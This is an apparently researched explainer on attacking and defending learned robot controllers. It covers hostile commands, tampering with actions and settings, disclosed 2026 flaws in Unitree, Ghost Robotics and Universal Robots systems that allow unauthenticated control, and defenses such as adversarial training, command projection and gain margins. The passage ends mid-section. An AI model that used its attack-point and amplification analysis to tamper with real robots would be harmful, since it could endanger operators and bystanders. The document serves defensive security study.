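# Adversarial commands to learned robot controllers and the safety filters that limit them

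## How do commands reach a learned robot controller, and who can change them?

A learned robot controller is a neural network that turns a robot's sensor readings and a request, such as "walk forward at half a metre per second", into joint movements. Engineers call the network a policy, the request a command and the network's output an action. Policies control many four-legged and humanoid robots, and some arms and wheeled machines, because a network trained extensively in simulation can often handle uneven ground or awkward contact where hand-written rules fail.

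A learned controller, or policy, normally receives commands as software messages. Without changing the network's weights, an outsider who can send these messages, or alter the policy's output before it reaches the motors, can make the robot move faster, harder or less steadily than its builders intended. Two protections are ordinary computer security and a safety filter, which checks each action while the robot runs and changes or replaces unsafe ones. How much either can do depends on the route a command takes through the machine.

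### From the operator to the motors

A four-legged robot on an inspection round may get its commands from an operator with a joystick or from a program that plans its route. Either way, each command is three numbers: a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate. Li (2026), in *When Is a Learned Command Adapter Worth It?*, writes them as c = (v_x, v_y, ω_z), measured relative to the robot's body, so v_x is the forward speed whichever way the robot faces. The command (0.5, 0, 0.2) means moving forward at half a metre per second while turning left at 0.2 radians per second, or about 11 degrees per second.

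Many robots send these numbers through ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, a set of libraries and tools for connecting robot programs. Its standard velocity message holds three straight-line speeds and three rotation rates. For a ground robot, the values it cannot use stay at zero.

The joystick program publishes its message to a topic, a named channel, and every program that subscribes to that topic, including the policy, receives a copy. Programs can exchange messages this way without either having to identify the other, so an engineer can replace the joystick with a planner without changing the policy, or add a program that logs the messages. This also allows several programs to publish to one topic at once, and a subscriber that keeps only the latest message will act on whichever arrived last.

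The policy joins the latest command to its observation, which for a walking robot usually includes joint angles and speeds, the tilt of the body, the previous action and sometimes a scan of the ground ahead. From these it computes the action, typically one target angle per joint, or twelve for a common four-legged design. The safety filter, on robots that have one, then passes or changes the action. Next the joint controllers turn each target angle q* into a torque, often by a rule that behaves like a spring with a damper:

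τ = k_p (q* − q) − k_d q̇

Here q is the joint's present angle, q̇ is its speed, k_p sets the stiffness, and k_d sets the damping. The motor electronics convert that torque into current.

The later stages run faster than the earlier ones. A joystick or planner typically sends 10 to 50 commands a second, a walking policy computes about 50 actions a second, and joint controllers run several hundred to a thousand or more times a second. At 50 actions a second, a filter has less than 20 milliseconds to check each action, and a joint controller running at 1,000 cycles a second tracks each target angle for 20 cycles before the next one arrives.

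### What training covers

In symbols, the policy is a function π of the observation o and the command c:

a = π(o, c)

Nobody writes this function by hand. Engineers obtain it by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries out actions in a simulator and an algorithm adjusts its weights towards whatever earned more reward. The training program draws a command at random from a fixed range and holds it for some seconds while the simulated robot moves. At every step a formula compares the speed the robot reached with the speed requested, and subtracts penalties for falls, jerky motion and wasted effort. A common form of the speed term is

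r = exp(−|v_command − v|² / 0.25)

with speeds in metres per second. A perfect match earns 1, a miss of half a metre per second earns about 0.37, and a miss of a full metre per second about 0.02. Thousands of simulated robots usually practise in parallel, each with its own command, and the algorithm pushes up the average

J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r_t ], with c drawn from the training range C,

where γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for a little less.

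Open-source training code for legged robots often sets C at −1 to 1 metre per second forwards and sideways, and −1 to 1 radian per second for turning. With that range, J does not depend on how the robot responds to a command of 3 metres per second. The network still computes an action for (3, 0, 0), just as it does for (0.5, 0, 0), and gives no error message. Engineers call this an out-of-distribution command. The term also covers unfamiliar patterns, such as a command that changes many times a second when the policy was trained only on steady ones, even if every value lies inside C.

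In normal use, the program that sends commands also keeps them within bounds. Li describes the usual arrangement, in which a task program multiplies the target's position relative to the robot by a constant and caps the result at a maximum. With a constant of 0.5 and a maximum of 1 metre per second, a target six metres ahead would give a speed of 3 metres per second, which the program reduces to 1. Because the cap is applied inside the task program, it limits that program's own mistakes but not commands that another program publishes on the same topic.

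Li's study also suggests how much control a person gains by setting the command. Li assumes that the engineer cannot see or change the policy's weights and can only watch the robot and choose the next command. Li's purpose is to save energy, but an intruder with access to the command topic would be in much the same position. Li used recorded simulation runs to train a second model that predicts the robot's movement from its observation and a candidate command. The predictions of short-term displacement reached an R² of at least 0.92, where 1 would be perfect. Within the range of commands the policy accepts, a person who sets the command can therefore largely predict where the robot will go without knowing how the network works internally. Li sampled no commands outside that range, so the result does not show how predictable the robot would be there.

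### Where an outsider could act

Software usually rescales the numbers on both sides of the policy, partly because networks train better when their inputs have similar sizes. With the scaling written out, the target angles become

q* = q₀ + s_a · π(s_o · o, s_c · c)

where q₀ is a resting pose and each s is a gain, a factor that multiplies a signal. Every symbol on the right, apart from the network itself and the resting pose, corresponds to a place where an outsider could interfere.

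| Point | What the outsider changes | Access it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Command, c | The requested speed or turning rate | The ability to publish to the command topic, through a place on the robot's network, an operator's account, or control of a planner or cloud service that sends commands |
| Observation, o | The robot's apparent posture, motion or surroundings | The ability to publish to a sensor topic, control of a sensor's driver software, or a position close enough to deceive the sensor itself |
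| Action, a | Target angles, torques or speeds on their way to the motors | The ability to publish to the action topic, if policy and motor driver are separate programs; otherwise the ability to run code on the robot's computer |
| Settings, s | Gains, and the limits that other software enforces | Write access to parameters or configuration files, over the network, through a maintenance login or by hand |

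Interference in the first row is a command attack, and interference in the third is an action attack. A single attack can affect several rows, since one false value soon produces others. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, therefore classify attacks by the first trust boundary the attacker breaks, regardless of the final damage. They apply this rule to robots that run large language or vision models, but it works just as well here.

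*ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model* (Moulard, Hortala and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that follows a moving object and speeds up in proportion to the distance between them. If a malicious tracking program reports that the object is very far away, the robot suddenly accelerates into its user. If that robot had a learned policy, the policy would receive a well-formed command from the legitimate publisher. Checking who sent the command would not detect the attack, because the false distance entered one step earlier, in the tracking program's report.

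Moulard and colleagues also score each threat from 1 to 3 on five criteria, including the damage it could do and how easy it is to carry out. Writing to a communication channel without authorization and changing configuration values each get the full 15 points, while taking over the operating system to alter the robot's data gets 11. All three get the top mark for damage, and the operating-system attack scores lower mainly because the team judged it much harder. The scores are expert judgements, not measurements, from a draft last revised in 2021, so the ranking deserves more weight than the totals. The ranking suggests that an intruder may not need deep access to do serious harm.

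Changes to settings are easy to overlook because they need not produce an unusual message on any topic. If s_c doubles, a legitimate request for 0.8 metres per second reaches the policy as 1.6. Moulard and colleagues note that an intruder could remove the robot's joint limits by editing the file that describes its body, which is usually stored on the robot. The change would remain after the intruder disconnected. A user could also misconfigure the robot by accident, and the same team gives that threat the full 15 points too.

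Researchers have covered these points unevenly. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) reviews 89 studies on the security of humanoid robots, roughly a third of which deal with ROS and its messaging layer. Liu and colleagues, whose review covers 58 recorded attacks up to August 2026, list the same layer among the neglected ones. The two reviews count different things because *SoK* covers robot security broadly, while Liu and colleagues mostly cover robots built around large AI models. Together, they suggest that researchers have studied the message layer a good deal as a networking problem but rather less as a route into a learned model. Liu and colleagues also warn that the number of papers on an attack measures researchers' interest, not how likely the attack is.

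### Who may publish

ROS 2 usually sends messages through a networking standard called DDS, the Data Distribution Service. When a program starts, DDS announces it to the others on the network. By default, publishers and subscribers with matching topics then connect automatically, without a password or certificate. ROS 2 includes security features that give each program a cryptographic identity, encrypt the traffic and restrict which topics a program may write to, but they stay off until the integrator creates the keys and turns them on. Until then, any program that can reach the network can publish messages. ROS 2 programs also let other programs on the network change many of their parameters, or settings, by default.

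One commercial example is the Go2, a four-legged robot from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. *CVE-2026-27509*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), reports that firmware versions 1.1.7 to 1.1.9, and 1.1.11 on the EDU model, do not authenticate publishers on one of the robot's DDS topics or check what they are allowed to do. An attacker on the same network can gain full administrative control of the robot's computer without a login, but the attack takes effect only once somebody presses a particular key on the handheld controller. The entry names no fixed version. The topic does not carry walking commands, so this is not strictly a command attack, but the same check is missing.

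### Flaws disclosed in 2026

Other disclosures from the same year differ in how close an attacker must be and in which of the four points they expose.

The Vision 60, a rugged four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics that armed forces and security teams use, is the most direct case. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), a 27 July advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists three high-severity flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's mobile app. One lets anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi network control its movements and operate the emergency stop without logging in. Another lets an attacker on the local network disconnect the rightful operator and keep them from regaining control. Many safety plans rely on a human being able to take over, and this flaw removes that safeguard. INCIBE listed no solution, and Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked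 robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), a news round-up of 4 December, reported none either.

Industrial arms have had a comparable problem. *CVE-2026-8153* (2026), an advisory from the Danish collaborative-arm maker Universal Robots, describes a flaw in every release of the company's PolyScope 5 software before 5.25.1, which fixes it. When the Dashboard Server, an interface for operating the arm remotely, is on, an attacker who can reach its network port can run code on the robot's operating system without logging in. Reaching the port usually requires being inside the factory's network already. The company rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10. For customers who cannot update at once, it recommends turning the Dashboard Server off where nothing uses it, limiting access to trusted machines and keeping the robot behind a firewall. *ICSA-26-134-17* (2026), a notice of 14 May from the US cybersecurity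 agency CISA, lists the product as in use worldwide in critical manufacturing and states that the agency had received no reports of public exploitation of the flaw.

A learned policy for a robot arm often runs on a separate computer and sends its targets to the arm's own controller. An intruder who has taken over that controller can change the commands after the policy and any safety filter beside it have run, so the arm could move differently from what the filter approved.

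The Unitree G1 EDU, the research and education version of a humanoid robot, has two flaws that can each give an attacker full administrative control. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) describes an attack from the same or an adjoining network that requires no login, and lists firmware up to and including 1.5.2 as affected. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) describes an attack on the same firmware from Bluetooth range, without pairing or credentials. Olivier Laflamme, the researcher who found both flaws, reached the Locomotion PC, the computer that runs the robot's movement. An intruder with that control could in principle change the command, the observation, the action and the settings, and could switch off a safety filter on the same machine.

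The patch status of the G1 is less clear than that of the PolyScope arms. Unitree closed a gap in its cloud service in July 2026, before Laflamme published. *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 28 August 2026) explains that the cloud-assisted Bluetooth route has since required either an account bound to that robot or prior possession of its secret key. The official description, "without pairing or credentials", is therefore too broad for the current route. At the time of the article, The Hacker News could find no confirmed firmware fix for either flaw. Modern Robotics & A.I. has since reported, citing Laflamme, that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not tested it. Owners should install the update, but assessors cannot cite independent confirmation that it works.

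None of the official records mentions a learned policy. They show that outsiders could reach the parts of a system that hold or carry commands, actions and settings, but not what would happen next. There is also little evidence of actual attacks. Surve and colleagues, writing in 2025, knew of no major, publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid.

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group with links to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a database of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that, by the group's count, 167 of the 255 robot-specific entries allow an attack over a network without a login or any action by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255, or about half, compared with 90% of the entries for AI software.

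## What can a hostile command do to a learned controller?

How much harm an outsider can do through a robot's command topic depends on how strongly the policy's output responds to the command and on what the policy was trained on.

### How a command moves the joints

Hold the observation fixed and change the command by a small amount δc. The action then changes by about

δa ≈ J δc

where J, the policy's Jacobian with respect to the command, is a table of slopes. Each entry gives the change in one joint's target for a unit change in one number of the command, so a robot with twelve joints and a three-number command has a table of 12 rows and 3 columns. The slopes depend on the observation, so the same change of command can have a large effect at one moment of the stride and a small one at another.

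Suppose that at some moment an extra metre per second of requested forward speed would raise one hip target by 0.3 radians and lower the knee target by 0.5. If an intruder changes the request from 0.5 to 0.7 metres per second, then

δa ≈ (0.3, −0.5) × 0.2 = (0.06, −0.10) radians

or about 3 degrees at the hip and 6 at the knee. The joint controller multiplies that shift by its stiffness k_p. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*, set k_p to 20 newton-metres per radian on a Unitree Go2, and at that setting the knee torque would change at once by 2 newton-metres.

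In *Latent Jacobian Steer*, Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues (2026) used the same relation in reverse. They chose a joint movement, used J to find command changes that would roughly produce it, and tried them in simulation. Their policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid had not been trained with objects. With its weights unchanged, it climbed over a hurdle, lifted a shutter and went under it, and pushed a door open with a cube in its hands. Commands can evidently make a policy perform movements it was never trained to make. However, the method requires access to the weights. This policy also takes a command of 256 numbers, whereas a three-number command can shift the joint targets in at most three independent directions at any moment, which gives an intruder much coarser control.

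The estimate δa ≈ J δc holds only for small changes. For larger ones, engineers use a Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which

‖π(o, c₁) − π(o, c₂)‖ ≤ L ‖c₁ − c₂‖

for every pair of commands in a given range. The double bars stand for overall size, the square root of the summed squares. As He and Nakamura (2026), in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, explain, a cap on J's largest stretching factor throughout the range gives such a bound. If L in the example were 0.8 radians per metre per second, the change of 0.2 could move the joint targets by at most 0.16 radians in total. A jump from 0.5 to 3 metres per second could move them by up to 2 radians, or about 115 degrees, which is roughly the full travel of a four-legged robot's knee. The bound would still be correct, but it would rule out very little.

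Engineers can reduce L during training by penalising steep slopes. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) adds the squared size of J to the training loss, while He and Nakamura penalise only the part that exceeds a budget. Both penalties apply to slopes with respect to the robot's own state, because they are meant to make movement smoother or softer. To limit the effect of hostile commands, an engineer would also have to penalise slopes with respect to the command. The penalty would still act only on situations sampled in training, so it would give no guarantee for commands outside them.

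A bound computed from the network's weights holds for all inputs. It is the product of the layers' stretching factors, and according to *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), it can be loose compared with the policy's true sensitivity. For example, three layers with a factor of 5 each give a bound of 125, even if the real slopes never exceed 1. Flattening the policy can also make it less useful. A policy with L = 0 would ignore its operator, and according to *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026), a single limit for all inputs can keep training from reaching the best policy.

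L limits a single action but not the movement that follows. The altered action changes the robot's posture, which changes the next observation, and this cycle repeats 50 times a second. A small L makes a violent first response less likely but does not guarantee that the robot will stay upright.

### What the policy never practised

Training never evaluates a controller's response to out-of-distribution commands, so the resulting action depends only on the network's structure. Many walking policies use an activation function called ELU, which passes positive values through unchanged. Far outside the training range, such a network's output usually grows roughly in proportion to the command.

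The ranges differ a good deal between policies, for example among those trained in *PROOF* (2026), *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) and *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025).

| Set-up | Forward speed (m/s) | Sideways speed (m/s) | Turning rate (rad/s) | New command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PROOF* | 0 to 1.2 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1.5 to 1.5 | Every 4 to 8 seconds |
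| *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* | 0 to 1.9 | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.2 | Every 10 seconds |
| *Learning to Walk With Less* | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | Once per episode |

A command to walk slowly backwards is out of distribution for two of these three policies. A sideways speed of 0.5 metres per second is routine for two of them but 2.5 times the limit for the third. Whether a command is safe depends on the policy as well as the number, so a limit that suits one policy may be wrong for its replacement.

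The policy may also have hardly trained on some commands inside the range. If training draws each of the three numbers evenly, only about one command in a thousand has all three in the top tenth of their magnitudes. Wu and colleagues found such extremes common in real use, so they made 20% of the training commands combinations of maximum speeds.

*SuperMimic* (2026) shows that a learned controller can fall when given commands that its motion data barely covers. It tested 672 commands on a simulated humanoid, holding each for five seconds from a standing start and repeating it four times. A policy trained by distillation, which depended on a library of recorded motions, fell in every trial on seven of the commands. All seven combined walking with a turn of at least 2.8 radians per second (about 160 degrees per second), where the library had almost no data. Each policy in the comparison came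 from a single training run, so chance may partly explain which seven commands failed.

### Too large, too fast or badly timed

A command can be hostile because of its size. In *PACE*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained several policies for a four-legged robot on speeds of up to 1 metre per second, then requested a steady 2 metres per second in simulation. Their baseline policy fell repeatedly at first. Commands like this are the easiest to recognise because the problem is visible in a single message.

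Commands can also stay within the range but change too fast. If a policy in training receives a new command every 4 seconds and takes 50 actions a second, each command lasts 200 steps, so the policy gets very little practice in the moments just after a change. When the commanded direction reverses several times a second, the robot may plant a foot to go one way just as it receives a command to go the other. Each command may be ordinary on its own, and the average may even be zero.

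In other cases each command is normal and changes are infrequent, but the order or timing of the commands causes the harm. *Optimizing Bipedal Locomotion for The 100m Dash With Comparison to Human Running* (2025) describes a timing problem that arose without an attacker. A running controller for Cassie, a two-legged robot, had to switch from a stepping policy to a standing one when it received a signal to stop. Switching immediately succeeded less than 10% of the time, both in simulation and on the real robot. Waiting for a suitable point in the stride raised the success rate to about two in three, and with a further adjustment to the speed command, all of more than 20 trials succeeded. Even a request to stop can therefore make a robot fall if it takes effect at the wrong moment, although these success rates don't apply directly to a single policy, because Cassie was changing policies as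 well as commands.

The order of positions in a command can also affect whether a robot falls. *CMP* (Cheng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied a four-legged robot with an arm, whose command is a short path for the gripper to follow. In simulation, an existing policy, UMI-on-Legs, avoided falling in 85.3% of runs on familiar paths, but in only 19.0% on the same paths in reverse.

The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) suggests that an attacker could time commands to the weak points of a stride, which video of the robot may reveal. This is still a hypothesis. In the ETH Zurich experiments the survey cites, bounded commands alone did not make a strong controller fall, but combined attacks on several inputs did.

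### Policies that cope outside their range

Some policies follow commands well beyond what they practised. PACE, the method Han and colleagues tested, continuously estimates the torque that a simple model of the robot does not account for, such as the effect of a heavy load. It corrects the joint torques by that amount and gives the estimate to the policy as an extra input. With the same training range as the baseline, the robot using PACE stayed upright at 2 metres per second. Its median error in forward speed was 0.11 metres per second, and the error was below 0.25 metres per second for 95% of the run.

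An out-of-distribution command therefore need not cause a fall, and the design of the whole controller affects the outcome. The evidence is narrow, though, because Han and colleagues tested only one steady command, straight ahead, for 12 seconds in simulation. They did not combine the high speed with a turn, command it in reverse, or change it during the run.

In training, Wu and colleagues capped a robot's forward speed at 2 metres per second on flat ground, 1.5 on slopes and 1 on stairs and obstacles. They removed the caps for tests on the real robot, and it still followed its commands. On wooden stairs it averaged 1.31 metres per second with a tracking error of 0.15. But that speed was within the range used in training on flat ground, so only its combination with stairs was new. The paper also reports a speed of 4.01 metres per second, but this came from a separate model trained for fast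 running on flat ground.

Wu and colleagues' simulated tests include sudden stops and abrupt diagonal changes, which is more than most such studies try, but the commands follow a fixed programme. Neither team let an opponent choose the commands or search for a harmful sequence.

A policy may also limit its own response to a command. *Loco-Loco-RL* (2026) describes a small humanoid that followed a varying speed command with smoother and weaker movements than requested. On rough ground, it sometimes did not follow the command in order to stay stable. A fall ends a training episode and prevents the policy from earning further rewards in it, so training can produce this caution without an explicit rule. The caution is welcome, but engineers cannot rely on it in situations where training did not include the relevant falls.

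### Training on hostile commands

One way to prepare a policy is to let it practise against an opponent. The opponent, or adversary, is a second network that earns reward when the policy does badly. Training then looks for the policy with the best result against the most damaging adversary:

max over π, min over ν of E[ Σ γ^t r_t ]

where ν is the adversary and the rest is the average reward from ordinary training.

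In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains*, Maslennikov, Zaliaev and colleagues (2025) trained a walking policy against an adversary for TopA, a two-legged robot 70 centimetres tall and weighing 20 kilograms. They first trained the policy alone for 1,000 iterations. Next they froze it and trained the adversary for 200 iterations to alter the velocity command, falsify the sensed direction of gravity and push on the robot's feet. Then they froze the adversary and trained the policy against it for 200 iterations. They repeated the two 200-iteration stages five times.

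The team tested the result by telling the simulated robot to walk forward at 0.5 metres per second and adding random noise to the command. The noise increased in steps from 0.1 to 0.7 metres per second for the straight-line speeds and from 0.5 to 2.0 radians per second for the turning rate, with 100 runs at each setting. At the highest noise level, the ordinary policy succeeded in 12% of runs and the adversarially trained one in 73%.

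With 100 runs per setting, chance cannot explain a gap that wide, but the cause is less clear. The adversary also interfered with the gravity reading and the feet, so the gain may not come from the altered commands alone. The policy also received another 1,000 iterations of training, in five rounds of 200, and the paper does not mention whether the ordinary policy received the same. The ordinary policy was also a weak baseline, since it fell in a separate tracking test while walking forward at 0.5 metres per second with no noise added to the command.

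The noise test also does not separate the effect of large commands from that of rapid changes. Maslennikov and colleagues give neither the range of commands used in training nor how often the noise changed, so a reader cannot tell which caused the falls. The team did not repeat the noise test on the real robot, but both policies completed a 100-metre indoor course on it, the ordinary one in about 6 minutes and the adversarially trained one in 3.1 minutes.

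Random noise is a weaker test than deliberate interference. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) compares the two on a small wheeled robot. Chosen changes to the robot's observations drove it off the track in 17 of 19 runs, while random changes of the same maximum size never did so in 5 runs. Those attacks altered what the robot sensed, not its commands, but the same difference probably holds for commands. A 73% success rate under random noise therefore likely overstates how well the policy would do against someone who chooses the commands.

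### Projecting commands back to what the policy can do

The other defense is to change the command before the policy acts on it. Cheng and colleagues do this with a method called Competence Manifold Projection (CMP). "Competence" here means what the policy can do safely, which may exclude some tasks it was trained on because it failed at them every time.

The robot is a Unitree Go2 with an arm on its back. The command describes the gripper's path with four poses of six numbers each, 24 numbers in all. Safe paths are few and scattered among the possible ones, and a small change can turn a feasible path into one the arm cannot follow. Checking the 24 numbers directly would therefore be very hard.

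An extra network, the encoder, first compresses the path and the robot's current state into six numbers, called z. The policy receives only z and the state, not the original path. The encoder and the policy are trained together, so an engineer cannot simply attach CMP to a finished policy from a supplier.

During training, a third network estimates W(s, z), the highest probability that the robot will stay safe indefinitely if it acts on z now and receives the best possible commands afterwards. It learns from recorded runs. The target value is 0 at a fall and 1 if the run reaches its time limit. For every earlier step it is

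W_t = 0.2 Ŵ(s_{t+1}, 0) + 0.8 W_{t+1}

where Ŵ(s_{t+1}, 0) is the network's current estimate for the next state with z at zero, which training makes close to the safest choice. If that estimate stays at 0.9, the targets for the three steps before a fall, counting backwards, are 0.18, 0.32 and 0.44. The warning thus spreads back to the commands that led to the fall.

Training also arranges the space of z so that distance from zero indicates danger. It pushes the encoder to spread each command's z over a radius of about

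R = 1 / (W + ε)³

within fixed limits, where ε is 1 minus the average W in the current batch. If the average is 0.9, a command with W at 0.9 gets a radius of 1, and a command with W at 0.5 gets about 4.6. Risky commands end up far out and safe ones near the centre.

When the robot runs, the check is then very simple:

z_safe = z × min(1, R_safe / ‖z‖)

With R_safe at 2, the filter leaves a z of length 1.5 unchanged and scales a z of length 5 by 0.4, to length 2. Scaling keeps the direction of z, so the robot attempts a milder version of the request instead of stopping. The whole controller took 2.99 milliseconds per step, compared with 2.97 for UMI-on-Legs, which has no such protection.

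Cheng and colleagues compared the two on 7,000 simulated paths for each main type of test and on 15 tasks with the real robot, with three trials per task. The table gives the share of runs that ended without a fall or other unsafe contact.

| Test | UMI-on-Legs | CMP |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, familiar paths | 85.3% | 94.7% |
| Simulation, targets behind the robot | 4.7% | 46.9% |
| Simulation, sudden errors in the position estimate | 6.9% | 40.3% |
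| Simulation, reversed paths | 19.0% | 65.2% |
| Real robot, familiar tasks | 80.0% | 100% |
| Real robot, moderately unfamiliar tasks | 0% | 93.3% |
| Real robot, extreme tasks | 0% | 86.7% |

Another run set R_safe to 100, which in effect turns the projection off. The CMP network then survived 94.9% of familiar paths but only 5.1% of those with targets behind the robot. The projection therefore accounts for almost all of the gain on rear targets, while the gain on familiar paths comes from the rest of the design.

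The robot could survive without following the command. On rear targets, the gripper was on average 79 centimetres from where it should have been, compared with 4.5 centimetres on familiar paths. Lowering R_safe makes the robot fall less but follow commands less closely. When it was lowered to 1, survival on rear targets rose to 82.5%, but the error on familiar paths more than tripled, to 15.6 centimetres.

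Simpler remedies did much better than CMP on rear targets, the problem they were designed for. Clipping commands to fixed limits gave 90.2% survival, and adding rear targets to the training data gave 87.0%. On reversed paths, however, they gave only 33.0% and 30.2%, about half of CMP's survival rate. An integrator who knows which bad commands to expect may do better with a fixed rule, but CMP offers more protection against unanticipated ones.

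CMP failed in 3 of its 45 trials on the real robot. In one, the safety estimate was too high and the robot began to oscillate. In the other two, the command was still unsafe after projection. The team also compared the estimate with the judgments of five people, who assessed whether the robot could still recover in each of 500 simulated states. Where the network estimated the chance of staying safe at above 0.8, the judges agreed in 97.6% of cases. The estimate was less reliable between 0.6 and 0.8. Nearly a quarter of the states fell in that range, and the judges considered more than half of those unrecoverable.

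The main gap for security is that nobody in these tests was trying to defeat CMP. The unfamiliar commands came from rotated paths, reversed paths and simulated sensor errors. An attacker who knew the method could look for commands that are inside the safe radius but still make the robot fall, and the failures on the real robot suggest that some exist. Cheng and colleagues advise using CMP alongside an external safety monitor, not in place of one. Like adversarial training, CMP works on the policy's inputs, so it doesn't protect against an outsider who amplifies the policy's outputs.

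## What happens when the controller's output is amplified?

In an action attack, the policy receives a legitimate command and true sensor readings and computes a sensible action. An outsider then changes that action before it reaches the motors, for example on the action topic, in the computer's memory or through a scaling setting.

### Adding and multiplying

An additive attack adds a bias b to the action, and a multiplicative attack multiplies it by a gain g:

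a′ = a + b  (additive)

a′ = g · a  (multiplicative)

On a robot with several joints, the bias b and gain g can differ from joint to joint. A gain of 1 changes nothing, a gain above 1 amplifies the action, a gain of 0 blocks it and a negative gain reverses it. If the policy commands a knee to move 0.2 radians from its resting pose, a bias of 0.1 turns that into 0.3, and a gain of 2 turns it into 0.4. If the policy commands no movement from that pose, the bias still moves the knee but the gain has no effect. A multiplicative attack may therefore go unnoticed until the policy must command a large movement, for instance to recover from a stumble. Doubling the output scale s_a in the robot's settings is a multiplicative attack with g = 2 and requires no false message.

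Checks on the policy's inputs miss both kinds. The command is within its limits, so it passes a range check, and it also passes a method like CMP, which projects risky commands back to safe ones. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that action attacks can often bypass defenses that examine what the controller perceives. The sensors then record the robot's odd movement, but those readings are true, and a slippery floor or a heavy load could produce similar ones, so a search for false inputs finds nothing. Even a check on the policy's output fails if it comes before the point where the outsider interferes.

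### How amplification makes a stable robot unstable

Suppose a wheeled robot has to hold its position on a straight line. Its position error e is how far it is beyond the target, and its policy outputs a velocity of −Ke. With K at 2 per second, a robot that is half a metre too far forward reverses at 1 metre per second. The policy updates the velocity every Δt = 0.1 seconds. If an outsider multiplies each velocity by g, the error after one update is

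e(t+1) = e(t) − gK e(t) Δt = (1 − gKΔt) e(t)

Every update therefore multiplies the error by the same number, 1 − 0.2g. The error dies away only if that number is between −1 and 1, which requires

0 < g < 2 / (KΔt) = 10

The table follows a robot that starts 1 metre from its target.

| Gain g | Error multiplied by | Error after 1, 2 and 3 updates (m) | After 10 updates (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
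| 1 | 0.8 | 0.80, 0.64, 0.51 | 0.11 | Settles smoothly |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Arrives in one update |
| 8 | −0.6 | −0.60, 0.36, −0.22 | 0.006 | Overshoots, then settles |
| 10 | −1 | −1, 1, −1 | 1 | Swings back and forth indefinitely |
| 11 | −1.2 | −1.20, 1.44, −1.73 | 6.2 | Diverges |
| −1 | 1.2 | 1.20, 1.44, 1.73 | 6.2 | Runs away from the target |

The policy is the same in every row. At g = 11 it still outputs the right velocity for the error it measures, but the amplified velocity carries the robot past the target to a point farther from it than where the robot started. The next correction and overshoot are both larger. In practice a clamp or the motors' limits would stop the overshoots from growing, though the robot might keep oscillating.

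Amplifying the controller's output can make a robot dangerous even if it remains stable. At g = 8, the error shrinks faster than at g = 1, but the robot sets off at 16 metres per second instead of 2.

A constant bias moves this robot off target without making it unstable. With g = 1 and a bias b added to the velocity, the error settles at b/K, so a bias of 0.4 metres per second leaves the robot 20 centimetres from its target. The policy's corrections oppose the bias and eventually balance it, but under amplification they cause the instability. An outsider who can read each action a could also produce a gain of g by adding a bias of (g − 1)a, which changes at every step.

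The limit of 10 applies only to this example. If the policy acted 50 times a second, the same formula would give a limit of 50. Delay lowers the limit. If the position reading arrived one update late, the error would follow e(t+1) = e(t) − gKΔt e(t−1), which is stable only for gains below 5. Real robots have delays in their sensors, computers and motors, so an assessor should not rely on the simple formula.

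### Measuring how much gain a policy tolerates

A control loop's gain margin is the largest gain at which it remains stable. Engineers can calculate it exactly for simple linear systems, but a neural network is nonlinear, so *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design* (2019) computes the margin of a learned flight controller numerically.

In *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019) estimate margins by experiment, without a mathematical model of the machine. They start the system near the state it should hold, multiply the policy's action by a factor κ, and watch whether the system settles. Repeating the run with other values of κ gives the largest and smallest factors the system tolerates. Delaying the observations instead gives a delay margin. They used such margins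 to tune controllers that balance a pendulum on a rotating arm, in simulation and on hardware.

Good performance in ordinary tests does not imply a large margin. Turchetta and colleagues cite a classical result in control theory that a controller can be optimal for a noisy system and still be arbitrarily close to instability. They also note that stability is a local property, so a margin measured near one state may not hold near another. For a walking robot, an assessor would have to repeat the measurement at several speeds and on several surfaces, and the results would still not cover every posture during a fall.

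Engineers can also build the margin into training. The method in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) alternates an ordinary reinforcement learning step with a mathematical test, and accepts the new weights directly only if they meet the required margins. The test requires a model of the machine's dynamics. Such a model is much harder to supply for a robot that makes and breaks contact with the ground than for a pendulum.

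### Action attacks in simulation

Early research on action attacks focused on additive ones. In *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019) gave a simulated attacker a budget that capped how much it could change the actions. One version of the attack had the same budget at every step and chose the most damaging change within it. The other simulated several steps ahead and could save its budget for the steps where it would do the most harm.

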